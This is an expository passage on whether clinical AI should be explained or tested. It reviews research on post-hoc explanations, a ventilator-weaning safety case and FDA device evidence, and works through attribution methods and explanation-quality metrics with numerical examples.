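Researchers who favour testing are especially critical of post-hoc explanations. In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that a physician who reads one may feel she understands the prediction when she has seen only an approximation of how the model reached it. They call this "ersatz understanding".

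High lactate added 6 points to the surgical patient's risk. Because high lactate fits sepsis, the nurse may conclude that the score is sound. But the explanation would look just as sensible if the model gave lactate far too much weight. It becomes more useful if the nurse has information the model lacks, such as that the patient has just had a seizure, which can raise lactate by itself. Even then, the explanation helps only if it accurately reflects how the model scored this patient, and Babic and colleagues stress that nobody can guarantee the quality of a post-hoc explanation in advance.

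Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, also focus on decisions about individual patients. They review cases in which explanation methods fail and show how those failures could mislead a clinician. They recommend rigorous testing, on data from the original setting and from elsewhere, as a more direct way to get what people hope explanations will provide. They warn against requiring clinical models to be explainable.

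Babic and colleagues give further reasons against such a requirement. Changing a few pixels in an image can produce a very different explanation, and even experts may be unable to say why. After an accident, an approximate explanation of the model could mislead investigators, particularly if the device combines several opaque components that each need their own explanation. Requiring a sufficiently faithful explanation for every model could also keep some of the most accurate models off the market, because they are the hardest to approximate.

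These arguments rest mainly on how the methods work. They show that an explanation can mislead a clinician, but trials with clinicians are needed to measure how often this happens. They also leave room for other uses of explanations. Babic and colleagues accept that approximations may help researchers generate hypotheses and improve a system. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report of a talk by Ghassemi, says that her research suggests people see explainable AI as more trustworthy even when it is less accurate. Such trust is dangerous at the bedside, but much less so for an engineer who can check the explanation against further tests.

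As an alternative, Babic and colleagues suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output changes. The nurse could enter a normal lactate and watch the risk fall from 15% to 9%. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the result comes from the model itself, so it shows exactly how the model responds to the values she tries, though not whether the original estimate of 15% was right.

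### Rationing dialysis

Babic and colleagues favour interpretable models for some decisions. If a hospital had too few dialysis machines and used predictions of kidney damage to decide who gets one, they would use an interpretable model from the outset, with rules set in advance, even if it were less accurate. They describe the lost accuracy as "the price we pay for procedural fairness". But for a network that detects irregular heart rhythms from an electrocardiogram, they think accuracy matters more than understanding.

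A cardiologist can check whether the patient had the irregular rhythm. A trial of the dialysis model could show how many people survived but not whether the rule for choosing them was fair, and someone refused a machine has a claim to know the rule. The comparison with drugs does not help here because a drug is not used to decide who receives treatment.

The boundary between aiding diagnosis and rationing care depends on how a hospital uses the model. A sepsis score that prompts a nurse to examine a patient is a diagnostic aid, but a hospital that gives its one free intensive care bed to the patient with the highest score is using the same model to ration care.

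### Language models and implementation risk

In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025) apply the case against requiring interpretability to language models. They say that building interpretable versions "may be impossible", and conclude that hospitals should judge language models by the risk of putting them into use. They give little argument for the impossibility, but Mishra's *Black-box AI in Medicine* offers a reason that would support it. Mishra argues that deep networks are powerful because they track far more variables than a person can hold in mind, so restricting a network to what people can follow removes much of what makes it work. Mishra also doubts that interpretable models will keep up, since they depend on human understanding of a disease, which may grow more slowly than data and computing power.

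This argument is persuasive for a language model with billions of parameters, which nobody could read the way they read a points-based score. It does not show that every task needs such a model at the bedside, because a language model can instead write decision rules that people can inspect.

Allen and colleagues also make the comparison with drugs, citing paracetamol and statins as treatments that people use without understanding them. Paracetamol is the better example, since researchers know well how statins lower cholesterol. The paper's main contribution is a three-step procedure. A hospital first asks whether there is a reasonable scientific case for the system, then looks for practical, ethical and legal obstacles, and finally weighs harms against benefits, considering their probability, their severity and the uncertainty of the estimates. The result puts the system in one of three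 categories.

| Category | Example | What the hospital must do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Language model that writes discharge summaries | Monitor it in use |
| Moderate risk | Language model that judges urgency in an emergency department | Get ethics approval, keep human oversight and compare it with existing practice |
| High risk | Model that selects embryos for IVF | Get ethics approval, keep human oversight and begin with early studies of safety and usefulness |

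Allen and colleagues consider a proposed system called Consent-GPT, a language model that would talk to patients before surgery and seek their informed consent. It could give false information, miss signs that a patient is confused or under pressure, or persuade patients too effectively. They rate it as moderate risk. At first, the surgeon would review every patient's consent. Later, people might review only the conversations that the system, a clinician or the patient had flagged. A trial or a prospective study would compare the process with ordinary consent.

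The procedure sensibly requires more evidence where more could go wrong. But Allen and colleagues deliberately set no numerical boundaries between the categories, so two hospitals could classify the same system differently. They class diagnostic image analysis as minimal risk, so it needs no ethics approval and can go straight to monitoring after an accuracy check. The COVID-19 networks that relied on X-ray markers could have passed such a check on images from familiar sources. Allen and colleagues also rate a model for allocating donor livers as moderate risk and do not require it to be interpretable, whereas Babic and colleagues' reasoning about dialysis would seem to require interpretability.

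They concede that opacity prevents some kinds of evaluation, such as assessing the risks in how a system reaches its decisions. Interpretability could therefore still be useful, by making estimates of a system's risk less uncertain. Prince and Savulescu (2026), in *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?*, argue that neither accuracy nor explainability is enough by itself, and that the urgency and seriousness of the decision, the patient's consent and regulatory oversight also matter. An opaque model might then be acceptable in an emergency, when a fast and accurate answer could save a life, but harder to justify when there is time to look for alternatives.

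### The missing trials

All these proposals depend on good evidence about how models perform, but for most commercial devices there is little evidence about patient outcomes. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved up to 5 December 2025. Lunde took the devices from the FDA's database and an American College of Radiology catalogue, then searched a US trial registry and the medical literature for studies of them.

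| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluation of patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient-centred outcomes here include death, illness and readmission to hospital. Most of the studies (62%) were observational, with small, homogeneous groups of patients, and they often excluded vulnerable people.

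A search like this can miss trials that researchers registered only in other countries or under an earlier product name. Devices cleared in 2025 also had little time to complete a trial. Some devices may not need a trial that measures deaths, such as software that sharpens scans rather than warning of sepsis. Even if the search missed nine out of ten evaluations of patient outcomes, the true number would be 30, or about 2% of devices.

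The FDA's rules help explain the shortage. Babic and colleagues note that most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. Most AI devices therefore have no trial results for experts to examine, which weakens the comparison that Babic and colleagues draw with drugs. They say that a physician can reasonably prescribe a drug without knowing its trial results because she knows that the FDA and other experts have examined them.

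Supporters of clinical testing argue that hospitals need more trials, and that more explanations would not make up for the lack of them. Babic and colleagues want regulators to put more emphasis on well-designed trials, at least for higher-risk devices. Neither a heatmap nor a simple points score removes the need to test a device. This seems right as a long-term policy, but it is less helpful to a hospital choosing a model this year. If the hospital strictly applied the testing standard for drugs, it could use very few of the devices on the market. If it relaxes that standard, it needs other evidence of how a model might fail.

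## The case for explaining opaque models as safety evidence

Some researchers think explanations of opaque models can supply part of this evidence. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, show how explanations could fit into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They argue that explanations help answer questions that test scores do not, such as whether a model relies on inputs that make clinical sense, though they do not think explanations can prove a model safe. NHS standards already require safety cases for health software, and *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes adding explanations to them.

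### Two networks with almost the same score

*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) compares two neural networks that predict when an intensive care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. The networks had AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.93 and accuracies of 86.5% and 87.1%, so these figures would have given a hospital little reason to prefer either. Attributions showed that one network gave almost no weight to age and gender, while the other gave weight to both and less to things a clinician would normally consider, such as the ventilator's mode and the depth of the patient's breaths.

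McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the network that ignores age and gender is less biased, because removing such inputs rarely removes the risk of bias. The attributions therefore do not show which network is safer, but they do give a regulator a specific reason to compare error rates for men and women and for older and younger patients. The regulator could make those comparisons without the attributions, but there are many possible subgroups, and the attributions help the regulator choose which to check first.

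Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, recommend that developers use explanations as a check before clinical testing. They cite a model that seemed to pick out high-risk patients from X-rays at Mount Sinai hospital but had learned to recognise the X-ray machine used for intensive care patients. Its performance collapsed at other hospitals. Testing there was enough to expose the fault, but an explanation might have done so sooner and more cheaply.

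Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue that hospitals can both explain a model and test it, rather than choosing between the two. They think developers should use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before trials, because trials are slow and expensive and most drugs that enter them fail. This could save a lot of money, but it could also eliminate a model that had found a real pattern unknown to doctors.

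Cinà and colleagues also question London's comparison of AI with drugs. They think AI is more like an X-ray machine than a drug in that somebody has to understand how it can fail, which is why hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines.

They partly accept Ghassemi and colleagues' doubts about explaining single predictions, but think those doubts apply mostly to images, where a heatmap does not show what the model detected in the highlighted area. If an attribution highlights glucose in a patient's record, a physician at least knows what glucose is and can judge whether it should matter, though not whether the model weights it correctly.

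Amann and colleagues go further than the others and call explainability a necessary feature of clinical AI. They argue that if developers can explain a model and choose not to, they weaken physicians' ability to catch its mistakes. They mostly assume that explanations help physicians catch mistakes, and their argument depends on this.

### How to compute an attribution

Many attribution methods are additive. They split a prediction f(x) into a baseline φ₀, often the model's average output, and a contribution φᵢ from each input. *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives the general form:

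f(x) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ

The methods differ in how they choose the contributions. LIME, which Ribeiro and Singh (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model around a single patient:

1. Make many copies of the patient's record and change some of the values in each.
2. Run the opaque model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight πₖ, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the real patient.
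4. Fit a short weighted sum g to the results, and use its coefficients as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME chooses the g that minimises

Σₖ πₖ [f(zₖ) − g(zₖ)]² + Ω(g)

where zₖ is one of the copies and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the number of inputs in g. If lactate has a coefficient of 0.03 for the surgical patient, one more unit of lactate would raise her predicted risk by about 3 percentage points. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the random sampling makes the result uncertain. Running LIME again produces different copies and may produce different coefficients.

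Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs and the winnings are the prediction. Suppose a sepsis model has only two inputs and gives these risks for one patient:

| Inputs the model receives | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Lactate only | 0.30 |
| Blood pressure only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.60 |

If the model receives lactate first, lactate raises the risk from the baseline of 0.10 to 0.30, a contribution of 0.20. If the model receives blood pressure first, lactate raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.60, a contribution of 0.40. Lactate's Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, 0.30. Blood pressure contributes 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.20. Adding both values to the baseline gives the full prediction of 0.60.

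Separately, the two inputs would add 0.20 and 0.10. The model adds another 0.20 only when both are abnormal, and the Shapley method splits this amount equally between them. A reader who sees only the final values cannot tell that the model assigns extra risk to the combination.

For n inputs, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S is any set of inputs that leaves out input i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the prediction when the model receives only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With 25 inputs there are about 34 million sets, so software usually estimates the values. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the general-purpose version of SHAP, a popular tool for this, assumes that the inputs are independent and the model is linear.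 Lactate and blood pressure are not independent in sepsis.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions. The attributions must add up to the prediction. An input that equals its reference value must get an attribution of zero. And if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination with other inputs, its attribution must not fall.

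*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this result holds only after someone has chosen v, and that choice affects the attributions. A model that needs a blood pressure reading cannot run on lactate alone, so the software has to fill in a value. It could use readings from patients in general, which gave the figures in the table, or from patients with similarly high lactate, whose blood pressure tends to be low. Suppose the second choice raises both single-input risks to 0.40. Lactate and blood pressure then get 0.25 each, so lactate no longer looks more important, although neither the model nor the patient has changed.

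Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks and other models with smooth outputs. A gradient measures how fast the prediction rises as one input rises. Using the gradient at the patient's own values can be misleading, because the prediction may have levelled off. If lactate is already so high that more of it makes no difference, its gradient is zero, even if lactate is the main reason for the high score. Integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference patient x′ to the real patient x:

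IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference patient to 1 at the real one. A smooth model that fits the table is f = 0.10 + 0.20L + 0.10B + 0.20LB, where L and B are lactate and blood pressure, each scaled from 0 (normal) to 1 (this patient's value). Along the path, the gradient for lactate rises steadily from 0.20 to 0.40, averaging 0.30, and the gradient for blood pressure rises steadily from 0.10 to 0.30, averaging 0.20. These averages match the Shapley values, though the two methods can disagree for other models.

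McDermid and colleagues used DeepLIFT, which is faster than integrated gradients and usually gives similar results. It compares each network unit's activity for the real patient with its activity for a reference patient.

### Predicting when a patient can come off a ventilator

One of McDermid and colleagues' two networks is also the main example in Jia and colleagues' safety case. A patient on invasive ventilation has a tube in the windpipe. If doctors remove it too early, they may have to urgently reinsert it. If they wait too long, the patient risks pneumonia and other complications.

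*Prediction of Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jia, Kaul and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that predicts every hour whether a patient will be ready to have the breathing tube removed within the next hour. It uses 25 inputs, including vital signs, blood tests and ventilator settings. An output above 0.5 means ventilation should continue. The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital, and the team excluded most of the eligible admissions.

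| Selection step | Admissions left |
|---|---|
| Invasive ventilation | 8,860 |
| Adults who left hospital alive | 7,328 |
| Usable values for all 25 inputs | 2,685 |
| At least 8 hours of ventilation and no failed extubation | 2,299 |

An extubation failed if doctors had to put the tube back within 48 hours. The team trained the network on 1,839 of the remaining admissions, tuned it on 229 and tested it on 231. They also compared it with other models, and the 2022 paper reports new results.

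| Model | AUROC (2022) | AUROC (2021) | Accuracy (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.923 | 0.94 | 86% |
| Logistic regression | 0.827 | 0.83 | 82% |
| Support vector machine | 0.826 | 0.61 | 70% |
| Decision tree | 0.808 | 0.74 | 81% |
| Simpler neural network | 0.784 | 0.76 | 85% |
| Random forest | 0.748 | 0.77 | 87% |

Jia and colleagues say that developers should prefer an interpretable model if it performs about as well as an opaque one. Their convolutional network's AUROC was almost 0.10 higher than that of logistic regression, so they chose the network and explained it afterwards. They add that logistic regression would have been the right choice if readability had mattered more than performance.

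The real gap in AUROC between the convolutional network and the other models may be smaller than reported. In the 2021 results, the random forest was slightly more accurate than the convolutional network but had a far lower AUROC. For every model except the convolutional network, the AUROC is almost equal to the recall, or sensitivity (0.77 and 77% for the random forest, 0.83 and 84% for logistic regression). This pattern could arise if the team calculated the other models' AUROCs from yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities, which usually lowers them. That is only an inference, but the code is public, so other researchers could check it. If it is right, the main reason for choosing an opaque model is weaker than it looks.

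### How the explanations support the safety case

The safety case begins with the claim that the model meets its safety requirement that "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". Jia and colleagues divide this claim into smaller claims about the data, the choice of algorithm, the training and the final checks. They use a different kind of explanation to support each of three claims.

One claim is that the training respects the safety requirement. The team had to decide whether to train on patients with failed extubations, because some of them may have come off the ventilator too early and the network might learn to repeat the mistake. The team trained one network with these patients and one without, and their overall accuracy differed only slightly. The team then chose a test patient who needed to stay on the ventilator and on whom the networks disagreed. The network trained without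 failed extubations predicted this correctly, while the other predicted that the patient was ready to come off it.

To find out which training records had caused the error, the team could have deleted each record in turn and retrained the network, but this would have taken far too long. They used influence functions, which estimate the effect without retraining:

influence of z on t = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

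Here z is a training record, t is the test patient, and L is the network's error on a record. ∇L is the gradient of that error with respect to the network's weights, and H is a matrix describing how the total training error curves as those weights change. A positive result means that counting z more heavily in training would increase the error on t. Three of the 15 most harmful records came from patients with failed extubations, a group the team left out of the final training data.

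This is weak evidence. If all 249 patients with failed extubations were added to the 1,839 others, they would make up about 12% of the training group, so a random set of 15 records would include about two of theirs on average. The analysis also covers only one test patient, and the network trained on these cases was already known to be wrong about that patient.

A second claim is that the network has learned valid clinical associations. Jia and colleagues averaged DeepLIFT scores over the whole dataset and ranked the inputs. The top five were the patient's level of sedation, the oxygen concentration in the supplied air, the ventilator's mode, the peak pressure during a breath, and PEEP, the pressure the ventilator maintains in the lungs between breaths. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. The researchers compared the ranking with a published weaning checklist, consulted clinicians,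 and concluded that it made clinical sense.

The third claim is that the network is robust, meaning that small changes in the inputs do not flip its prediction. Jia and colleagues test this with counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a patient that get a different prediction. Software searches for the counterfactual closest to the real patient, and the greater the distance between them, the more robust the network. Distance can be the number of changed inputs, the sum of the sizes of the changes, or the square root of the sum of their squares. If two inputs change by 0.3 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, these distances are 2, 0.7 and 0.5. Jia and colleagues suggest the last for scoring robustness.

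Jia and colleagues give the example of a 78-year-old woman. The network's output for her was 0.93, meaning that she should stay on the ventilator. The software found three altered versions of her record, for which the outputs were 0.44, 0.17 and 0.36. Each version changed at least five inputs, which Jia and colleagues take as a sign that the network is robust for this patient. They acknowledge that a proper robustness score would need many more patients.

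But finding a counterfactual five changes away does not rule out a closer one. The counterfactual with an output of 0.17 changed nine inputs, including her blood oxygen pressure. Jia and colleagues (2021) report that reversing this one change moved the output only from 0.168 to 0.169, so the change was unnecessary. One of the five-change counterfactuals also altered her blood oxygen, so four changes might have been enough. A large distance is not always desirable, because a safe model should respond to a sudden collapse in a patient's oxygen level even if no other input changes.

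### What explanations cannot establish

Jia and colleagues say their evidence is not enough to justify using the network on patients, and that clinical trials will often be necessary. Explanations also cannot show that programmers wrote the software correctly, and developers must produce new ones after every update. Jia and colleagues accept Rudin's point that post-hoc explanations must sometimes be wrong, and note that researchers have not agreed how to decide which explanation methods are best.

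A more basic limit is that an explanation describes what a model does but doesn't justify it. McDermid and colleagues attribute the weight a model gives an input to what made its predictions accurate during training, and so to people's choices about data and design. The people who made those choices still have to justify them.

Amann and colleagues expect explanations to help mainly with systematic errors, such as bias against a group underrepresented in the training data. Random errors, such as those caused by a faulty reading, are harder to identify and may go unnoticed if the physician agrees with the model.

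Cinà and colleagues add that explanations are generally not evidence about causes. This matters for the counterfactuals, which Jia and colleagues suggest could help clinicians plan how to get a patient ready. In all three altered versions of the 78-year-old's record, PEEP drops from 10 to 5. A doctor could lower PEEP by changing a setting, and the network's output might fall, but her lungs would be no healthier. Jia and colleagues do say that the clinician has to form the plan and that the model does not recommend one.

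### From familiar inputs to a valid model

The weakest step in the safety case is inferring that a model has learned valid associations because clinicians recognise its inputs. For example, a list of the pneumonia model's important inputs that included asthma would have looked sensible to any doctor, even though the model treated asthma as protective. DeepLIFT scores have a plus or minus sign, but averaging them over thousands of records can hide an input that the model uses wrongly in a small group.

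An input can also look sensible because it reflects what doctors have already decided. Doctors often change the ventilator's mode when they think a patient is nearly ready to breathe alone, much as they order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis. The ventilator data also included hours of non-invasive support, which needs no tube in the windpipe. During those hours, the mode could indicate that the tube was already out. Clinicians would still recognise ventilator mode as relevant, and the network would still score well on the test.

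The training labels raise a similar concern because they appear to reflect when doctors removed the tube. Jia and colleagues note that doctors often do this late because they are slow to assess whether a patient is ready. A network could rely on all the right inputs and still learn to repeat these delays, which would violate the requirement that its predictions be timely.

Clinicians can also find reasons to accept very different rankings. Jia and colleagues say the low score for age is expected, but their 2021 paper lists age among the inputs that earlier studies used to predict weaning, so a high score would have been easy to defend too. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that people more readily believe explanations that confirm what they already think, and recommend training users and designing displays to counter this.

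The choice of reference patient creates another difficulty, because all the DeepLIFT scores measure differences from that patient. The team used an imaginary patient with the lowest recorded value of every input. Somebody with the lowest blood pressure, heart rate and oxygen level in the dataset would be close to death, yet the network's output for this patient was 0.13, meaning ready to come off the ventilator. The 78-year-old was taking no breaths of her own, which is an obvious reason to leave the tube in, but this input got a score of zero because the reference value was also zero.

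The value of a clinician's approval depends on how often faulty models produce rankings that look wrong, which the weaning study did not measure. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidate models have a serious hidden fault, and that clinicians approve the rankings of 72 of the 80 sound models. If they also approve 12 of the 20 faulty ones, then 12 of the 84 approved models are faulty, so approval lowers the chance of a fault only from 20% to 14%. If they approve just two of the faulty models, the chance falls to about 3%. Researchers could measure how often faulty models' rankings look wrong by building networks with known faults and showing clinicians their rankings mixed with those of sound networks.

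Disapproval of an explanation is more informative than approval. When an explanation points to an X-ray marker or a particular scanner, engineers have a specific fault to look for and can confirm it by changing that input, as DeGrave and colleagues did by swapping the markers. For the weaning network, engineers could remove the ventilator's mode and all the hours after the tube came out, retrain the network, and see how much of its AUROC of 0.923 remains. They could also check whether it would have recommended keeping the tube in for the 249 patients whose extubations failed.

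## How the quality of an explanation is measured

Jia and colleagues judged the weaning network's ranking of inputs partly by asking clinicians whether it made sense. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sort this and the many other ways to judge an explanation into three levels.

The most demanding way to measure an explanation's quality is to have experts use it in the real task. For example, researchers could give doctors a diagnostic model with and without its explanations and count the correct diagnoses in each case. A less demanding test gives people, who need not be doctors, a simplified task, such as reading an explanation and predicting the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The least demanding test involves no participants, and a computer calculates a proxy for quality, such as how few inputs the explanation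 mentions.

A proxy is useful only if explanations that score well on it also help people. Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which proxies suit which tasks. To find out, they suggested building a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method. Each cell would record how well people performed, but filling it would require a separate experiment.

Proxies are much cheaper than experiments, and researchers have invented hundreds of them. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,459 papers, found 362 that introduced a proxy or a new version of one, and sorted these proxies into 41 groups. Eighteen groups measure faithfulness directly and 12 measure plausibility. The most popular approach, with 119 papers, compares explanations with a known or annotated right answer. The next, with 75, changes the inputs that the explanation ranks as important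 and measures how the output changes. They found only two groups that anyone had used to evaluate written reasons, though they think 15 others could be adapted.

Few of these metrics come with a threshold that separates good explanations from bad ones, and Rizzo and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no metric has yet precisely quantified explainability. Papers also use the same name for different metrics, so a vendor that advertises a "consistency" of 0.9 could mean any of three things. Lago and colleagues use the word for what is also called stability. *Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, 2026) uses it for agreement between two explanation methods, and Dembinsky and colleagues use it for getting the same explanation when the method runs again on the same case.

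### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The best-known measures of faithfulness come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that classify text. Let m(x) be the probability the model gives to its prediction for input x, and let r be the part of x that the explanation picks out as important.

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

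If the explanation found everything the model relied on, removing r should greatly lower the probability, so high comprehensiveness is good. Keeping only r should barely change the probability, so low sufficiency is good, despite the name.

Suppose an opaque sepsis model gives a patient a risk of 0.80, and two explanation methods each rank two inputs as most important. Software "removes" an input by replacing it with a typical value.

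| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Top two inputs | Lactate, breathing rate | Lactate, temperature |
| Risk without them | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Risk with only them | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Sufficiency | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Combined score | 0.45 × 0.92 = 0.41 | 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14 |

The combined score here is comprehensiveness multiplied by one minus sufficiency. Explanation A is clearly better on all three measures. But an explanation with a comprehensiveness of 0.60 and a sufficiency of 0.31 would also score 0.41. It would name inputs that the prediction depends on heavily but leave out others that matter a lot, a fault that A does not have. It is therefore better to report comprehensiveness and sufficiency as well as their combined score.

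These scores are hard to compare across models. If a patient's predicted risk is 0.20, removing inputs cannot lower it by more than 0.20, however good the explanation. Explanations can therefore score higher on a model that tends to give extreme probabilities than on one that gives moderate ones. DeYoung and colleagues partly deal with this by also scoring explanations that pick words at random. On film reviews, keeping only the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's probability by 0.093 on average, compared with 0.330 for random words. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) also uses a random baseline, on hospital records. A method that cannot beat random choice has failed, but beating it by 0.1 on one model and 0.2 on another does not show that the second model has better explanations.

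The result also depends on how much of the input the software removes. DeYoung and colleagues average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. This choice can change which explanation method scores higher. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports scores for a model that predicts death from intensive care records. Integrated gradients had higher comprehensiveness than attention weights when 10% of the input was removed (0.057 against 0.045), but lower when 30% was removed (0.101 against 0.131).

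### Stability, overlap, sparsity and agreement

To check whether an explanation is stable, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, measure instability as

‖φ(x + ε) − φ(x)‖₂ / ( |f(x + ε) − f(x)| + δ )

Here φ(x) is the list of attributions for patient x, ε is a small change to the record, and f is the model's output. The numerator is the distance between the old and new attributions, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Dividing by the change in the output avoids penalising an explanation for changing when the model's prediction changed too. The small constant δ prevents division by zero.

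That constant, δ, can dominate the result. Suppose a slight change to the record moves the attributions for lactate and blood pressure from 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.28 and 0.22, while the output stays the same. The distance is 0.028, so the score is 28 if δ is 0.001 and 2.8 if δ is 0.01. A safety engineer would care most about this case, because the explanation changed and the model's output did not. Qureshi and colleagues avoid the problem by adding up the absolute changes in the attributions under random noise of a fixed size, which gives 0.04 here.

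No version of the stability metric can show that an explanation is correct, because a method that gave every patient the same attributions would get a perfect score even though its explanations would be useless.

For overlap with expert annotation, the usual measure is intersection over union:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If a heatmap highlights 400 pixels, a radiologist outlines 500, and 300 are in both, the union is 600 pixels and the IoU is 0.5. IoU measures plausibility, though people often report it as evidence that an explanation is correct. Dembinsky and colleagues list several ways it can mislead. A heatmap that always highlights the centre of the image can score well if the lesions are usually there. A faithful heatmap scores badly if the model uses the background, as the COVID-19 networks did with the X-ray markers.

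DeYoung and colleagues' results show that an explanation can score high on overlap but low on faithfulness. In one task, a model read a report of a clinical trial and decided whether the treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome. Attention weights matched the passages people had marked as evidence far better than gradients did (0.506 against 0.016, with 0.014 for random scoring). But the comprehensiveness of attention was −0.002, about the same as for random words, while that of gradients was 0.046. The model did not do very well on this task, which makes small differences hard to interpret, but gradients and LIME also had higher comprehensiveness than attention in the other six datasets.

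Human annotations are not a gold standard for faithfulness. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out that passages chosen by people may score poorly on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Annotators mark the words that would convince another person, which may differ from the words the model needs to make its prediction.

Sparsity is about how few inputs carry most of the explanation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues divide the sum of the absolute attributions by the square root of the sum of their squares:

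‖φ‖₁ / ‖φ‖₂

If one of four inputs gets 0.40 and the rest get nothing, the ratio is 1, the lowest possible. If all four get 0.10, it is 0.40 / 0.20 = 2. A short explanation is easier to read, but if the model uses 25 inputs, an explanation that names two of them looks good on this measure because it omits the other 23. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask how to compare a model that uses few inputs with one that uses few prototypes. A six-item points score and a network that compares a scan with six earlier scans both have six parts, but a clinician can check the points score much more thoroughly.

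Finally, researchers can check whether two methods rank the inputs alike. A common measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [ n(n² − 1) ]

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of input i and n is the number of inputs. If two methods rank five inputs identically except that one swaps the first and second and also the fourth and fifth, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. But two methods can agree because they share a mistake, such as testing the model on the same kind of unrealistic patient. When they disagree, the correlation does not show which one is wrong. Both may even be right, since Shapley values computed with different ways of filling in missing inputs answer slightly different questions.

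Comparing an interpretable model with an explained opaque one is also difficult because some metrics apply to only one of them. Qureshi and colleagues list which of their six metrics apply to each of five methods, including LIME, SHAP and the explainable boosting machine. Only simplicity and robustness (their name for stability) apply to all five. They do not calculate fidelity for the boosting machine because it has no separate explanation that could differ from the model. The metrics that cover both kinds of model are therefore the least useful for judging whether an explanation is correct.

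One test of fidelity for SHAP on tree models is whether the baseline and the attributions add up to the prediction. This test is weak because the sum always matches. In the earlier two-input example, the two ways of filling in missing values gave different attributions, but each set adds up to the prediction of 0.60 when combined with the baseline of 0.10. Both would therefore have perfect fidelity, though only one makes lactate look more important.

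### Deletion, retraining and randomised models

A more basic problem with deletion tests is that they may use unrealistic patients. To find the risk with only lactate and breathing rate, the software builds a patient with fast breathing, high lactate and average values for everything else. Such patients may hardly exist, and the model may never have been trained on one, so its output for them is less reliable. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) notes that a change in output may therefore come from the unfamiliar data rather than from losing an important input. The problem is worse for images, because a scan with squares blacked out doesn't resemble any scan a hospital would produce.

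One response is to retrain the model on data with the same gaps. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this approach as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Use an explanation method to rank the inputs for every case in the dataset.
2. Remove the top-ranked share of inputs from every case, in both the training and the test data.
3. Train a new model on what is left and measure its accuracy.
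4. Repeat with larger shares. The faster accuracy falls, the better the ranking.

The new models have seen gaps in training, so unfamiliarity no longer explains a fall in accuracy. This method takes a lot of computing because the benchmark repeats the training five times for each method and share. Comparing five methods at five shares means training 125 networks.

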